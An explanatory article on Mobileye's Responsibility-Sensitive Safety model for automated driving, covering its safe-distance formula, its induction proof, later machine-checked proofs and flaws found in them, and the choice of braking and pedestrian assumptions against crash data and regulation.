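# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: Mobileye's formal model of blame-free driving

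## Why Mobileye sought a proof, and what it was meant to prove

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for automated cars. It defines how much room a car must leave around itself, when a situation counts as dangerous, and how the car must then brake or steer. The model comes with a proof that a car following these rules never causes a crash, provided that the stated assumptions about the road and its other users hold.

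Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, all of Mobileye, introduced the model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which had reached its sixth version by October 2018. Shashua was Mobileye's chief executive and Shalev-Shwartz its vice-president of technology. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, described it as the world's largest supplier of cameras for driver assistance. The company still builds on the model. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) described RSS as the basis of the driving policy in Mobileye's automated vehicles, with the calculations running on the company's own EyeQ chips. Mobileye's current product page still presents the five rules from which the model grew.

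"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" divides a robot's work in the usual way, into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing turns the signals from cameras and other instruments into a description of the surroundings. Planning, which the paper calls driving policy, turns that description into a decision to keep going, brake or change lane. The RSS proof concerns this stage. Acting carries out the decision through the engine, brakes and steering, and the paper leaves it aside because control theory already handles it well. A crash can therefore begin with a sensing error, when the car fails to register a cyclist, or with a planning error, when it registers the cyclist and pulls out anyway.

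RSS addresses nominal safety, which concerns whether a car makes dangerous decisions even when every part is working. The car industry's main tradition of safety engineering is functional safety, which deals with faults such as a dead camera, a corrupted memory chip, or a program that hangs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that the existing functional-safety requirements could not establish nominal safety, because they were not designed for a road full of other drivers who react to what the car does.

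Because of this separation, the proof covers planning but not hardware and software failures. For those, Mobileye offered only a target of at most one resulting accident per billion hours. Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, challenged that target in an interview with EE Times, citing the car industry's history of software recalls. She also warned that what computer scientists consider provably safe is not what test engineers would consider safe.

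### The case against proving safety by mileage

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017) opens by arguing against trying to show that a car is safe by driving it a long way and counting the crashes. Human driving kills someone about once per million hours. The paper assumes that the public will not tolerate machines that kill at anything like that rate, and it calls for a thousandfold improvement, to one death per billion hours. It bases this figure on analogies with air bags and with aviation, where it is roughly the chance of a wing coming off in flight. Testing for an event that rare takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

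Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a car that fails with probability p in each hour, where p is below one in ten and the hours are independent. If testers drive it for m = 1/p hours, long enough to expect one failure, the chance that they see none is (1 − p)ᵐ. Since 1 − p is at least e⁻²ᵖ for such small p, that chance is at least e⁻², or about 13%. The bound is loose. For very small p, the chance is close to e⁻¹, about 37%, and it drops to 5% only after roughly 3/p hours of testing.

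Mobileye's paper gives the example of a car with an accident probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the company's target. After a hundred million hours of testing, the car may well have had no crashes, and no procedure using only its test record could then distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

Software updates multiply the testing required, because after any change to the planning software, even to a single line, the test miles must be driven again. Recordings of past drives can't replace those miles, because other drivers respond to the car. If it had braked a second earlier, the traffic around it would have moved differently. Mobileye does accept recorded data for testing sensing, since what a camera picks up depends much less on the car's choices. A simulator would solve the problem only if it reproduced human driving in full, including its recklessness, and Mobileye thinks validating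 such a simulator is harder than building a safe car.

In *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018), a reporter for The Register called this argument a straw man because, as far as he knew, nobody had demanded a billion hours of driving before automated cars could go on sale. That may be fair about regulation, but it doesn't affect the statistics. The argument's weaker point is its target of a thousandfold improvement in safety. Showing that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do requires only enough miles that human drivers would have killed several people. The requirement rises to tens of billions of miles only when the fleet must be shown to be a thousand times safer.

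Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has since driven far enough to test this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse all occurred at significantly lower rates than for human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers. By June 2026 the driverless distance had grown to 271.3 million miles, and Waymo published the following rates.

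| Crash outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Death alone | – | – | too few miles to test |

The 95% reduction means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone. At 30 miles an hour, its 271 million miles amount to about nine million hours, less than 1% of the billion hours needed for the 2017 target.

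Researchers outside the company found a somewhat smaller effect. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, according to the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

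The study period included no driving on freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, which makes their injury figures look better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe crashes of driverless and human-driven cars and found that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap in how often someone was hurt. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes. This seems to support the direction of the result, though not its exact size.

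Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about outcomes less severe than death when they called the statistical approach "naive at best". Their point about software updates has held up better. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. It approves each new release with a battery of tests and a written safety case, and later uses its mileage to check those approvals. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) still described the question of how safe is safe enough as unsettled.

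### From absolute safety to the duty of care

It is impossible to prove that a car will never be in a crash, though such a proof would make the counting unnecessary. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway may have one vehicle ahead, one behind and one on each side. If the driver on the left swerves into it, no braking or steering will prevent the collision. The designers can't forbid the car to get into that position, because it arises on every highway with more than two lanes and avoiding it would mean keeping the car off the road.

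Crash data show the same asymmetry, with good driving preventing most of the crashes in which a car would hit others but far fewer of those in which others would hit it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Among the more severe rear-end crashes in Jang's sample, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one.

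Human drivers live with this risk every day, and the law sets a standard for how they should behave under it. Tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with harm to others, imposes a duty to take reasonable care in any act that could hurt someone. This is called a duty of care, and what counts as reasonable changes with social norms and court decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the duty to mean that a driver should assume the worst that others might reasonably do, because a driver who had to allow for the worst they might conceivably do could never set off. RSS puts one interpretation of that idea into mathematical form, with numbers for things such as how hard the car ahead may brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle those numbers.

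They set three aims for the interpretation. It should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people already understand careful driving. They also wanted to prove that there would be no crashes if every road user followed it. It should be *useful*, meaning that a car following it can still get through traffic. An interpretation that let a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody behind need ever slow down would fail this test, because in practice the car would block the road. And it should be *efficiently verifiable*, meaning that an engineer can prove that a given car complies without tracing every chain of events that might follow from each move. They were concerned about what they call the butterfly effect, in which an innocent-looking manoeuvre later leads to a crash that the car can no longer avoid. They chose their rules so that they could rule this out with a proof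 by induction.

The rules themselves are ones that any driving instructor would recognise.

1. Do not hit the car in front. The driver behind keeps enough distance to stop even if the one ahead brakes hard.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. The same reasoning applies sideways, between neighbouring lanes.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A green light does not entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction.
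4. Take care where the view is poor. A child may be standing behind the parked van.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The fifth rule overrides traffic law. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) explained that the car may, for example, cross a solid line to avoid a collision. It may not avoid one collision by causing another that seems less severe, because judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something vital, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. He added that if society preferred to allow this, the model could do so by blaming whoever started the chain of crashes for all of them.

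### Responsibility, cause and liability

The first version of the paper framed this in terms of "accident blame", and its stated goal was a car that would never have an accident for which it was to blame. Later versions start from the duty of care and use the term *proper response* for the limits on acceleration and steering that apply once a situation has become dangerous, though two of the later definitions still refer to a "blame time".

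Mobileye's white paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* assigns responsibility for a crash to the road user who failed to make the proper response before it. Responsibility does not depend only on who hit whom. If two cars are crawling up a hill and the one in front rolls backwards into the other, the front driver is responsible by common sense, and the authors adjusted their definitions to agree.

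Responsibility in RSS also differs from cause. Suppose a crate falls off a lorry, a car brakes hard to avoid it, and a second car, following too closely, runs into the first. The crate set off the crash, but under RSS the driver of the second car is responsible for it. Legal liability is separate from both, because a court might divide the damages between that driver and the haulage firm, using evidence and rules that are not part of the model.

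One objection raised in the discussion under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post by David Manheim on the forum LessWrong, was that it is as hard to say who caused an accident as it is to say who is legally liable for it. If a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car slides into another, it is hard to say whether the saboteur caused the crash. The same difficulty arises when a car slides on an icy road that the council never salted.

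RSS does not require anyone to find the cause. Responsibility depends only on whether each road user kept the distance and braked as the rules require. This works well enough for visible ice. The parameters can take different values on wet or frozen roads, so a car following the rules keeps a longer distance, and one that does not is responsible whatever the council did. Oil that no sensor could detect is harder to handle, because the car can respond as promptly as it should and still be unable to slow down at the rate the proof assumes. The guarantee then no longer holds, and it may be that nobody on the road is responsible.

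Another complaint is that a company selling automated cars stands to gain from a rule that will often hold the other driver responsible. Observers quoted by EE Times asked how an industry could dare to define safety for its own product. Mobileye was open about its commercial interest. Shashua pointed out in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that manufacturers and their suppliers, never the passengers, would be liable after a crash. The white paper describes a future "seal of safety" that would let car makers limit their risk.

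Shashua replied that human judgement includes avoiding accidents, "not merely avoiding blame", and that the model reflects this by requiring a car with the right of way to give it up to prevent a collision. He also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS would assign responsibility contrary to common sense. He wrote that Mobileye had gone through 37 scenarios covering 99.4% of the six million crashes in a US government study and had found no such crash.

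This refutes the idea that RSS lets a car crash whenever another driver would be at fault. It does less to address the conflict of interest, because Mobileye both wrote the rules and judged that the scenarios agreed with them. Mobileye's proposal that regulators choose the parameters is a better safeguard. If a regulator decides that an automated car must allow for harder braking by the car ahead, the automated car has to keep a longer gap, and it becomes responsible for some rear-end crashes that would otherwise have been the other driver's responsibility.

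## Safe distance, proper response and the proof

School physics is enough to calculate the minimum safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with a simple road, a single lane on which nobody overtakes or reverses, and consider the worst case for the car behind. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car is speeding up. The rear car keeps speeding up for the whole response time ρ, then brakes as gently as the model allows. The gap is safe if the two cars still do not collide.

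### The following distance

Lemma 2 of the 2017 paper turns this definition into a formula. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. Let a be the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b the least braking it will then apply, and B the hardest braking of the front car. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero, if this comes out negative.

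The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops. During the response time, it travels vρ at its original speed and a further ½aρ² because it is accelerating. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed s stops after s/b seconds, at an average speed of s/2, and so needs s²/2b metres. The rear car starts braking at speed v + aρ, which gives the third term. The last term is the front car's stopping distance by the same rule, subtracted because the front car moves that far ahead before it stops.

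Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the rear car's response time is half a second. The rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time and then brakes at at least 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 12.5 m at its initial speed plus 0.4 m from accelerating during the response time, then 70.2 m while braking, a total of 83.1 m. The front car stops in 39.1 m, so the safe distance is 44 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following distances.

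| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 44 m |
| Rear car holds its speed during the response time | 36 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 52 m |
| Response time of one second | 66 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 83 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² | 114 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the assumption that the front car could stop instantly, because a planner would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, and traffic could not flow.

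The formula compares the two cars only once both have stopped, although they might touch earlier. The proof of Lemma 2 justifies this by showing when the gap is smallest. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is the slower one because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. This reasoning requires b to be less than B, which the proof assumes but the lemma does not list as a condition.

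### Dangerous situations and the induction

On the single-lane road, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

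The proof that this works is by induction over time. The rear car begins at rest and may not set off while the situation is dangerous, so it starts moving at a safe moment. If the situation stays safe from then on, no crash can happen, because the gap would have to fall below the safe distance before it could reach zero. Otherwise, there is a first moment at which the situation becomes dangerous. The gap has then only just dropped to the safe distance, which is long enough for the proper response to prevent a crash even if the front car brakes at the maximum rate. The response ends either because the gap has become safe or because the rear car has stopped and is waiting until it is. Both cases lead back to a safe moment, from which the same argument applies.

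This disposes of the butterfly effect, because an engineer has to check only that the car responds properly whenever a situation becomes dangerous.

At this point, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have proved that a car that responds properly will not hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than B and does not go backwards. The driver in front need not follow any other rule. The result does not rule out the car being hit from behind.

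When two cars are heading towards each other, both have to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance each travels during its response time. At 10 m/s each, with the limits of the example above, that comes to 37 m. Under the paper's rules, the driver on the correct side may brake more gently than the other driver.

### Several cars and several lanes

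RSS treats each of a car's neighbours in traffic separately. On a single lane, the proper response to each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest. The amount of computation grows only with the number of neighbours, whereas a planner that considered all their possible movements jointly would face far more combinations.

This shortcut depends on the rules never contradicting each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that one extra rule could create a contradiction. Suppose the model also required a driver to speed up a little when somebody approached fast from behind. A driver with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Resolving the conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together, and the induction, which runs over pairs of cars, would no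 longer work. So the model makes only the rear driver responsible for avoiding a rear-end collision, even though the driver in front might sometimes be able to prevent it.

The sideways rules follow the same pattern. Two cars are a safe sideways distance apart if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake until neither was moving sideways, and still have a small margin between them. As an illustration, suppose a car is drifting towards its neighbour at 1 m/s and the response time is half a second. If both cars can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² and brake sideways at 0.8 m/s², they need about 1.3 m plus the margin. The definitions also ignore small wobbles, because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

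A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close lengthways and sideways at the same time. Cars abreast of each other are always too close lengthways, and cars in a queue are always too close sideways, but neither is dangerous by itself. The proper response depends on which safe distance was lost last. If a driver swerves towards a car alongside, the sideways distance was lost last, so the swerving driver must stop moving sideways and the other driver must not move towards them. If a car in a queue gets too close to the one in front, the lengthways distance was lost last, so the rear car must brake.

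To apply this to a bend, the paper measures position along the lane and, in units of lane width, across it, which in effect straightens the road. A car that keeps to the edge of a widening lane then counts as driving straight, even though it is moving away from the lane's centre.

Lemma 5 uses these definitions to prove that there are no collisions if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly at all times and the lanes all share the same shape. The conclusion is much broader than the result about the car ahead, but the condition is also much more demanding, and no road with human drivers meets it. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the central idea of RSS as splitting the safety claim into a conditional claim and the assumption that its condition holds, then putting the proof effort into the conditional claim. It adds that the assumption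 may be too strong, or simply false.

The rule about avoiding any avoidable crash covers some cases in which another driver breaks the rules. If the other driver has failed to respond properly, the ego vehicle must look for an evasive manoeuvre. It predicts the other car's path naively, assuming the car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing, will slow until it stops. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision on that prediction and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. It must also begin within the limits that the proper response sets with respect to everyone else, so that the ego vehicle does not swerve into one car to avoid another. Lemma 5 therefore still holds, but the rule adds no guarantee of its own, because the other driver may not behave as predicted.

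Junctions need further definitions because roads that cross have no common "ahead" and "sideways". Relative to a main road, a car approaching on a side road has a high sideways speed, so the rules, applied literally, would make drivers on the main road slow down for everyone who came up to a stop sign. The rules for two routes can also conflict, for example by requiring a driver to follow the line of one road and keep to the centre of the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define safe distances for each pair of routes and give one route priority. To let cars join busy roads, they allow a driver without priority to pull out if the driver on the main road can stop in time.

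### Collisions midway through braking

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the physics in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* and found a case that the formula misses. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, so it was not an independent audit. If the rear car has the better brakes, the two cars can collide while braking even though their calculated stopping points are in the right order. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car and then ends up behind it again.

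Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration as before. Lemma 2 gives a safe distance of 27.4 m. During the response time, the rear car closes the gap by 5.9 m and ends up 13.5 m/s faster than the front car. It closes another 22.8 m before their speeds match at 4.5 m/s, so avoiding a collision requires a total gap of 28.7 m. Starting from 27.4 m, the rear car would hit the front car at a relative speed of about 3 m/s.

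If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with the same unequal brakes, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars need 2.4 m. Koopman and colleagues correct this by calculating both distances in such cases and keeping the larger.

This does not refute Lemma 2 as proved, since the proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the one in front. The paper's definition of a safe distance also still holds, because it rules out a collision at any point. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) extended that definition to any pattern of braking and kept the requirement that both cars come to a full stop without colliding. But an engineer could easily apply the formula without the proof's condition, because the 2017 paper itself suggests assuming stronger braking for automated cars than for human drivers. If the engineer did so and also assumed weak brakes on a heavily laden lorry ahead,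 the proof would not apply.

### What the machine-checked proofs established

A computer program that checks every step of a proof is good at finding conditions of this kind, but in 2018 such checking looked far off for RSS. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the proofs in the Mobileye paper were manual and sometimes only sketches, and they reported inconsistencies in its definitions. They knew of no automatic tool that could express the properties, let alone prove them, and they published five of the problems as a challenge.

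Researchers have since proved the main results with interactive proof assistants, in which a person supplies the argument and the software checks it. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used one called Isabelle/HOL and found "substantial shortcomings" in the written proof but confirmed the theorem. As they read it, the written proof relies on the inference that two cars do not collide during an interval if the front car is ahead at the beginning and end. That does not follow, because the rear car's position can pass the front car's and fall behind again in between, much as in the example with unequal brakes. Crisafulli and colleagues used 700 lines of proof to show a stronger result, that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances.

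Extending the result to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more lines, as Mobileye had expected. The proof for sideways movement was much harder than the 2017 paper had suggested. It required 64 cases, mainly because a car can drift left or right, whereas a car ahead only slows down and stops. Crisafulli and colleagues were still working on simultaneous forward and sideways movement, and on curved lanes and crossings.

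In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the lengthways rules are safe for cars going the same way and for cars going towards each other. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some behaviour within the assumed limits ends in a crash. Their proof for cars going the same way keeps the condition that the rear car's minimum braking is below the front car's maximum, so it doesn't cover the collisions that Koopman and colleagues found.

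A shorter gap therefore requires different assumptions. Crisafulli and colleagues replaced the highest acceleration the rear car might reach with its actual acceleration, which is available to its own computer, and proved that the resulting shorter distance is safe. For a car holding a steady 110 km/h, the required distance falls from 90 m to 69 m with a response time of one second, but only from 40 m to 39 m with 30 milliseconds, which they consider typical of an automated car. The main benefit for such a car is smoother driving, since it can ease off the accelerator early instead of switching between free driving and braking.

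*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* presents the first formal framework for proving that a way of driving through an intersection is safe. The researchers used it to derive a rule that, in their experiments, was safe without being overly cautious.

### Roads and brakes

All of this holds for idealised cars that accelerate and brake exactly as commanded. Crisafulli and colleagues list their idealisations, which include perfect sensors and no force other than the chosen acceleration. Strauss and Mitsch left out tyre friction because including it would leave their equations of motion without a simple solution.

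Koopman and colleagues examined how real road conditions affect braking. A car can brake only as hard as the friction between its tyres and the road allows. On a hill the tyres press less firmly on the surface, and on the way down gravity also works against the brakes. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning and have less left for stopping. Measuring position along the lane treats the bend as a straight road in the mathematics, but it doesn't account for this loss of grip.

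The ego vehicle may not reach the minimum braking rate that the proof requires if its brakes are worn, overheated or wet. The car ahead may slow down faster than the model assumes. Few cars can brake harder than 1 g, about 10 m/s², but better tyres or upgraded brakes may take one past any limit that the model sets, and a boulder falling into its path will stop it faster than any brakes. Grip can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

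Choosing the worst value for every parameter would restore the guarantee but greatly reduce permissiveness, meaning how freely the car can drive. Koopman and colleagues considered two cars at 25 m/s, with almost the same response time and acceleration as in the 44 m example, and calculated that an ego vehicle on ice needs to stay more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. A car that always assumed the worst values would have to keep that gap even on a dry road, which nobody would accept.

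Their remedy is to divide the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive, into many narrow sets. One might be a fairly flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another a steep, icy hill. Each set has its own braking limits and its own worst case, so engineers can prove the following distance for each separately and test it on a track. The car switches between sets as conditions change, and falls back on defensive behaviour such as stopping if conditions are outside them all.

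The uncertainty then lies in choosing the right set. Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like shuffling uncertainty around, but they argue that it cleanly separates what engineers can prove from what they must estimate. The separation is useful because a test engineer can ask how often the car mistakes ice for wet tarmac, which is a much narrower question than how often it crashes. But the car's safety still depends on judging the road correctly. The car also has to switch sets early. If it discovers ice only when it is 44 m behind another car, it is immediately hundreds of metres short of a safe distance. The induction does not apply in that case, because it assumes that the danger begins when the gap has only just become too small. Koopman and colleagues give the example of slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting for any sign of ice.

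Some recent extensions adjust the formula continuously. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images as well as text) to adapt safety limits to the surroundings. The ego vehicle's assumed braking depends on the reported road surface, and a further margin grows with speed and poor visibility, falling to zero when visibility is perfect. If an icy road were reported as dry, the gap would still be too short. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, instead replaces the RSS distances with ones based on physical limits. Its developers considered the usual distances deliberately conservative, which is desirable on the road but makes it harder to find situations that a car could only just survive.

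The response time can also vary. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied cars that send some of their computing to a remote server, which adds a wireless delay. They introduced a third state between safe and dangerous, called "guarded", in which the gap is too short for the slow remote computation but long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer and respond. The car prepares to switch while guarded and does so before the situation becomes dangerous at its own computer's faster response time, so the proper response always runs on board.

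## What a car may assume about other road users, and the IEEE 2846 standard

Each limit in the safe-distance formula is an assumption about how other people drive. In the 44 m example, with both cars at 25 m/s, the follower assumes the driver ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but cannot know how hard that car can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 31 m instead of 39 m. The follower may need 83 m to stop and now has only 75 m. It can hit the stationary car at about 8.8 m/s (32 km/h), even though it kept its distance and braked as the rules require.

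A gap of 52 m would have prevented this, and one of 83 m would allow for any braking, but would put the follower 3.3 seconds behind instead of 1.8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming harder braking makes the model sounder, because fewer real drivers exceed the assumed limit, but it also restricts how the car can drive. No proof can determine how much braking to assume. The researchers want regulators to choose the limits, because each one also determines what any driver, human or robotic, may expect of everyone else.

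The limits also impose duties. Once a situation is dangerous, the proper response forbids the front driver from braking harder than the assumed maximum, so in the example above RSS would hold the front driver responsible for the rear-end crash. A regulator who set the maximum too low would shorten following distances and also restrict how hard a car could brake in an emergency when another car was close behind.

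### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians, with different limits and a rule of priority for each type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. On some roads with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with signals, priority changes with the lights.

Somebody standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the person speeds up at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, covering 25 cm in each phase. An approaching car must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of 50 cm radius around the person. The circle is this small only because they assume the pedestrian reacts and stops within a second, whereas somebody looking at a phone could keep walking beyond it.

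When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement, and it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out anyway while the car has room to stop, the car must brake even though it has priority. Under the limits used in the 44 m example, a car travelling at 50 km/h may need 31 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

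Real pedestrians often ignore the lights, so a proof that assumes they will wait seems to provide little evidence about whether the car will kill one. Defenders of RSS can reply that the proof covers only crashes the car causes. This is a sound defence of the theorem, but officials deciding whether to admit robotaxis to a city also want to know how many people the cars will injure. That number depends on how often people step into the road and on what the car does in the last few metres. The RSS rule on evasive manoeuvres does not require the car to soften an impact it cannot avoid.

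Road users the car cannot see are harder to handle. Suppose a building hides the main road from a car waiting to join it. If the car had to allow for a hidden vehicle at any speed, it could never pull out, because a fast enough vehicle could always hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must then edge out slowly enough to be safe from anything below that speed. A car that others may be unable to see must also keep within that limit.

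Under RSS, a car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not dart into its path. The car must still allow for some sideways speed, and that speed determines how carefully it must drive. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers one metre in two-thirds of a second, which leaves a car with a half-second response time about a sixth of a second to brake. A child running at 4 m/s covers the same distance before the car has begun to respond. If cars had to allow for running children, they would have to crawl past every parked vehicle, but if they may ignore that possibility, they will sometimes hit a child without being responsible under RSS.

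### Crashes with no responsible party

Another hidden danger is a stationary car beyond the vehicle in front. The ego vehicle is following at a safe distance when the driver ahead swerves at the last moment, revealing the stationary car. In the 44 m example, the ego vehicle would have less than 50 m to stop, and stopping may take 83 m. It must swerve too if it safely can, but a car alongside may prevent that.

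The ego vehicle could rule out this crash by always allowing for a stopped car, but that amounts to assuming that the vehicle in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 m/s with brakes capable of 10 m/s² would then have to stay 45 m, or 1.5 seconds, behind, even ignoring its response time. Drivers on ordinary highways keep much closer. Instead, the ego vehicle may assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If so, the driver ahead can always brake in time to avoid the obstacle, and the ego vehicle can brake in time to avoid both.

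When the assumption fails, RSS does not identify anyone as responsible for the crash. The automated car complied with RSS throughout but still ran into the back of a stationary car, whose driver may have done nothing wrong. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash and can drive away, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether that driver can be blamed. They prove that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules, even with hidden road users, so a crash of this kind always involves a rule-breaker.

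### Fitting the limits to real traffic

To choose the limits, regulators need evidence about how people drive. One source is the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers on ordinary trips. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 6,146 cases of one car following another on a freeway, including 223 near-crashes. When they replaced the human follower with a simulated car that used RSS, at least 80% of the near-crashes became less severe.

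They also found the original safe distance too conservative. Their modified version replaced the greatest possible acceleration with the car's most recent acceleration and added a small gap at standstill. This substitution resembles the one that Crisafulli and colleagues proved safe. Simulated cars using the modified version drove faster on average and closer together. With one of the two controllers tested, the mean shortest time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of the near-crashes. But the substitution made acceleration less stable, and the researchers had to adapt both controllers.

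*Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used the same study to fit RSS to pedestrians. The researchers found nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in 8,000 trips, and the most frequent and most serious occurred when the pedestrian was crossing the road. They used an optimisation program to search for parameter values that made a simulated car as safe as possible without making it too cautious. With those values, the car was safer than both the human drivers and a standard automatic emergency braking system. This evidence is probably weaker than the car-following results, because a pedestrian may hurry or step back depending on what the car does, and a recording cannot show how the pedestrian would have reacted to a car that drove differently.

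The RSS proof needs a limit that other road users will not exceed, whereas fitting finds values that worked well in a particular set of recordings. The clearest example is *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic-prediction system that estimates RSS parameters from the past movements of the vehicles around the car. This makes the model less conservative, but a driver's gentle cruising is very little evidence of how hard they would brake in an emergency.

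Better information can let a car drive less cautiously without relying on such guesses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, suggests rules that account for turn signals, since signaling changes what others should expect of a car. It also describes an extension that allows a car to swerve as well as brake to avoid a crash, so it can safely keep a smaller gap.

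The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared RSS with the models regulators already used. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It originally covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h without lane changes. The regulation requires an automated car to avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided, so it defines a reference driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking.

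In one of the regulation's test scenarios, the car ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle. The automated car must avoid the obstacle if a reference driver following two seconds behind the car ahead would have avoided it. A manufacturer could not excuse such a crash by arguing that the driver ahead should have stopped.

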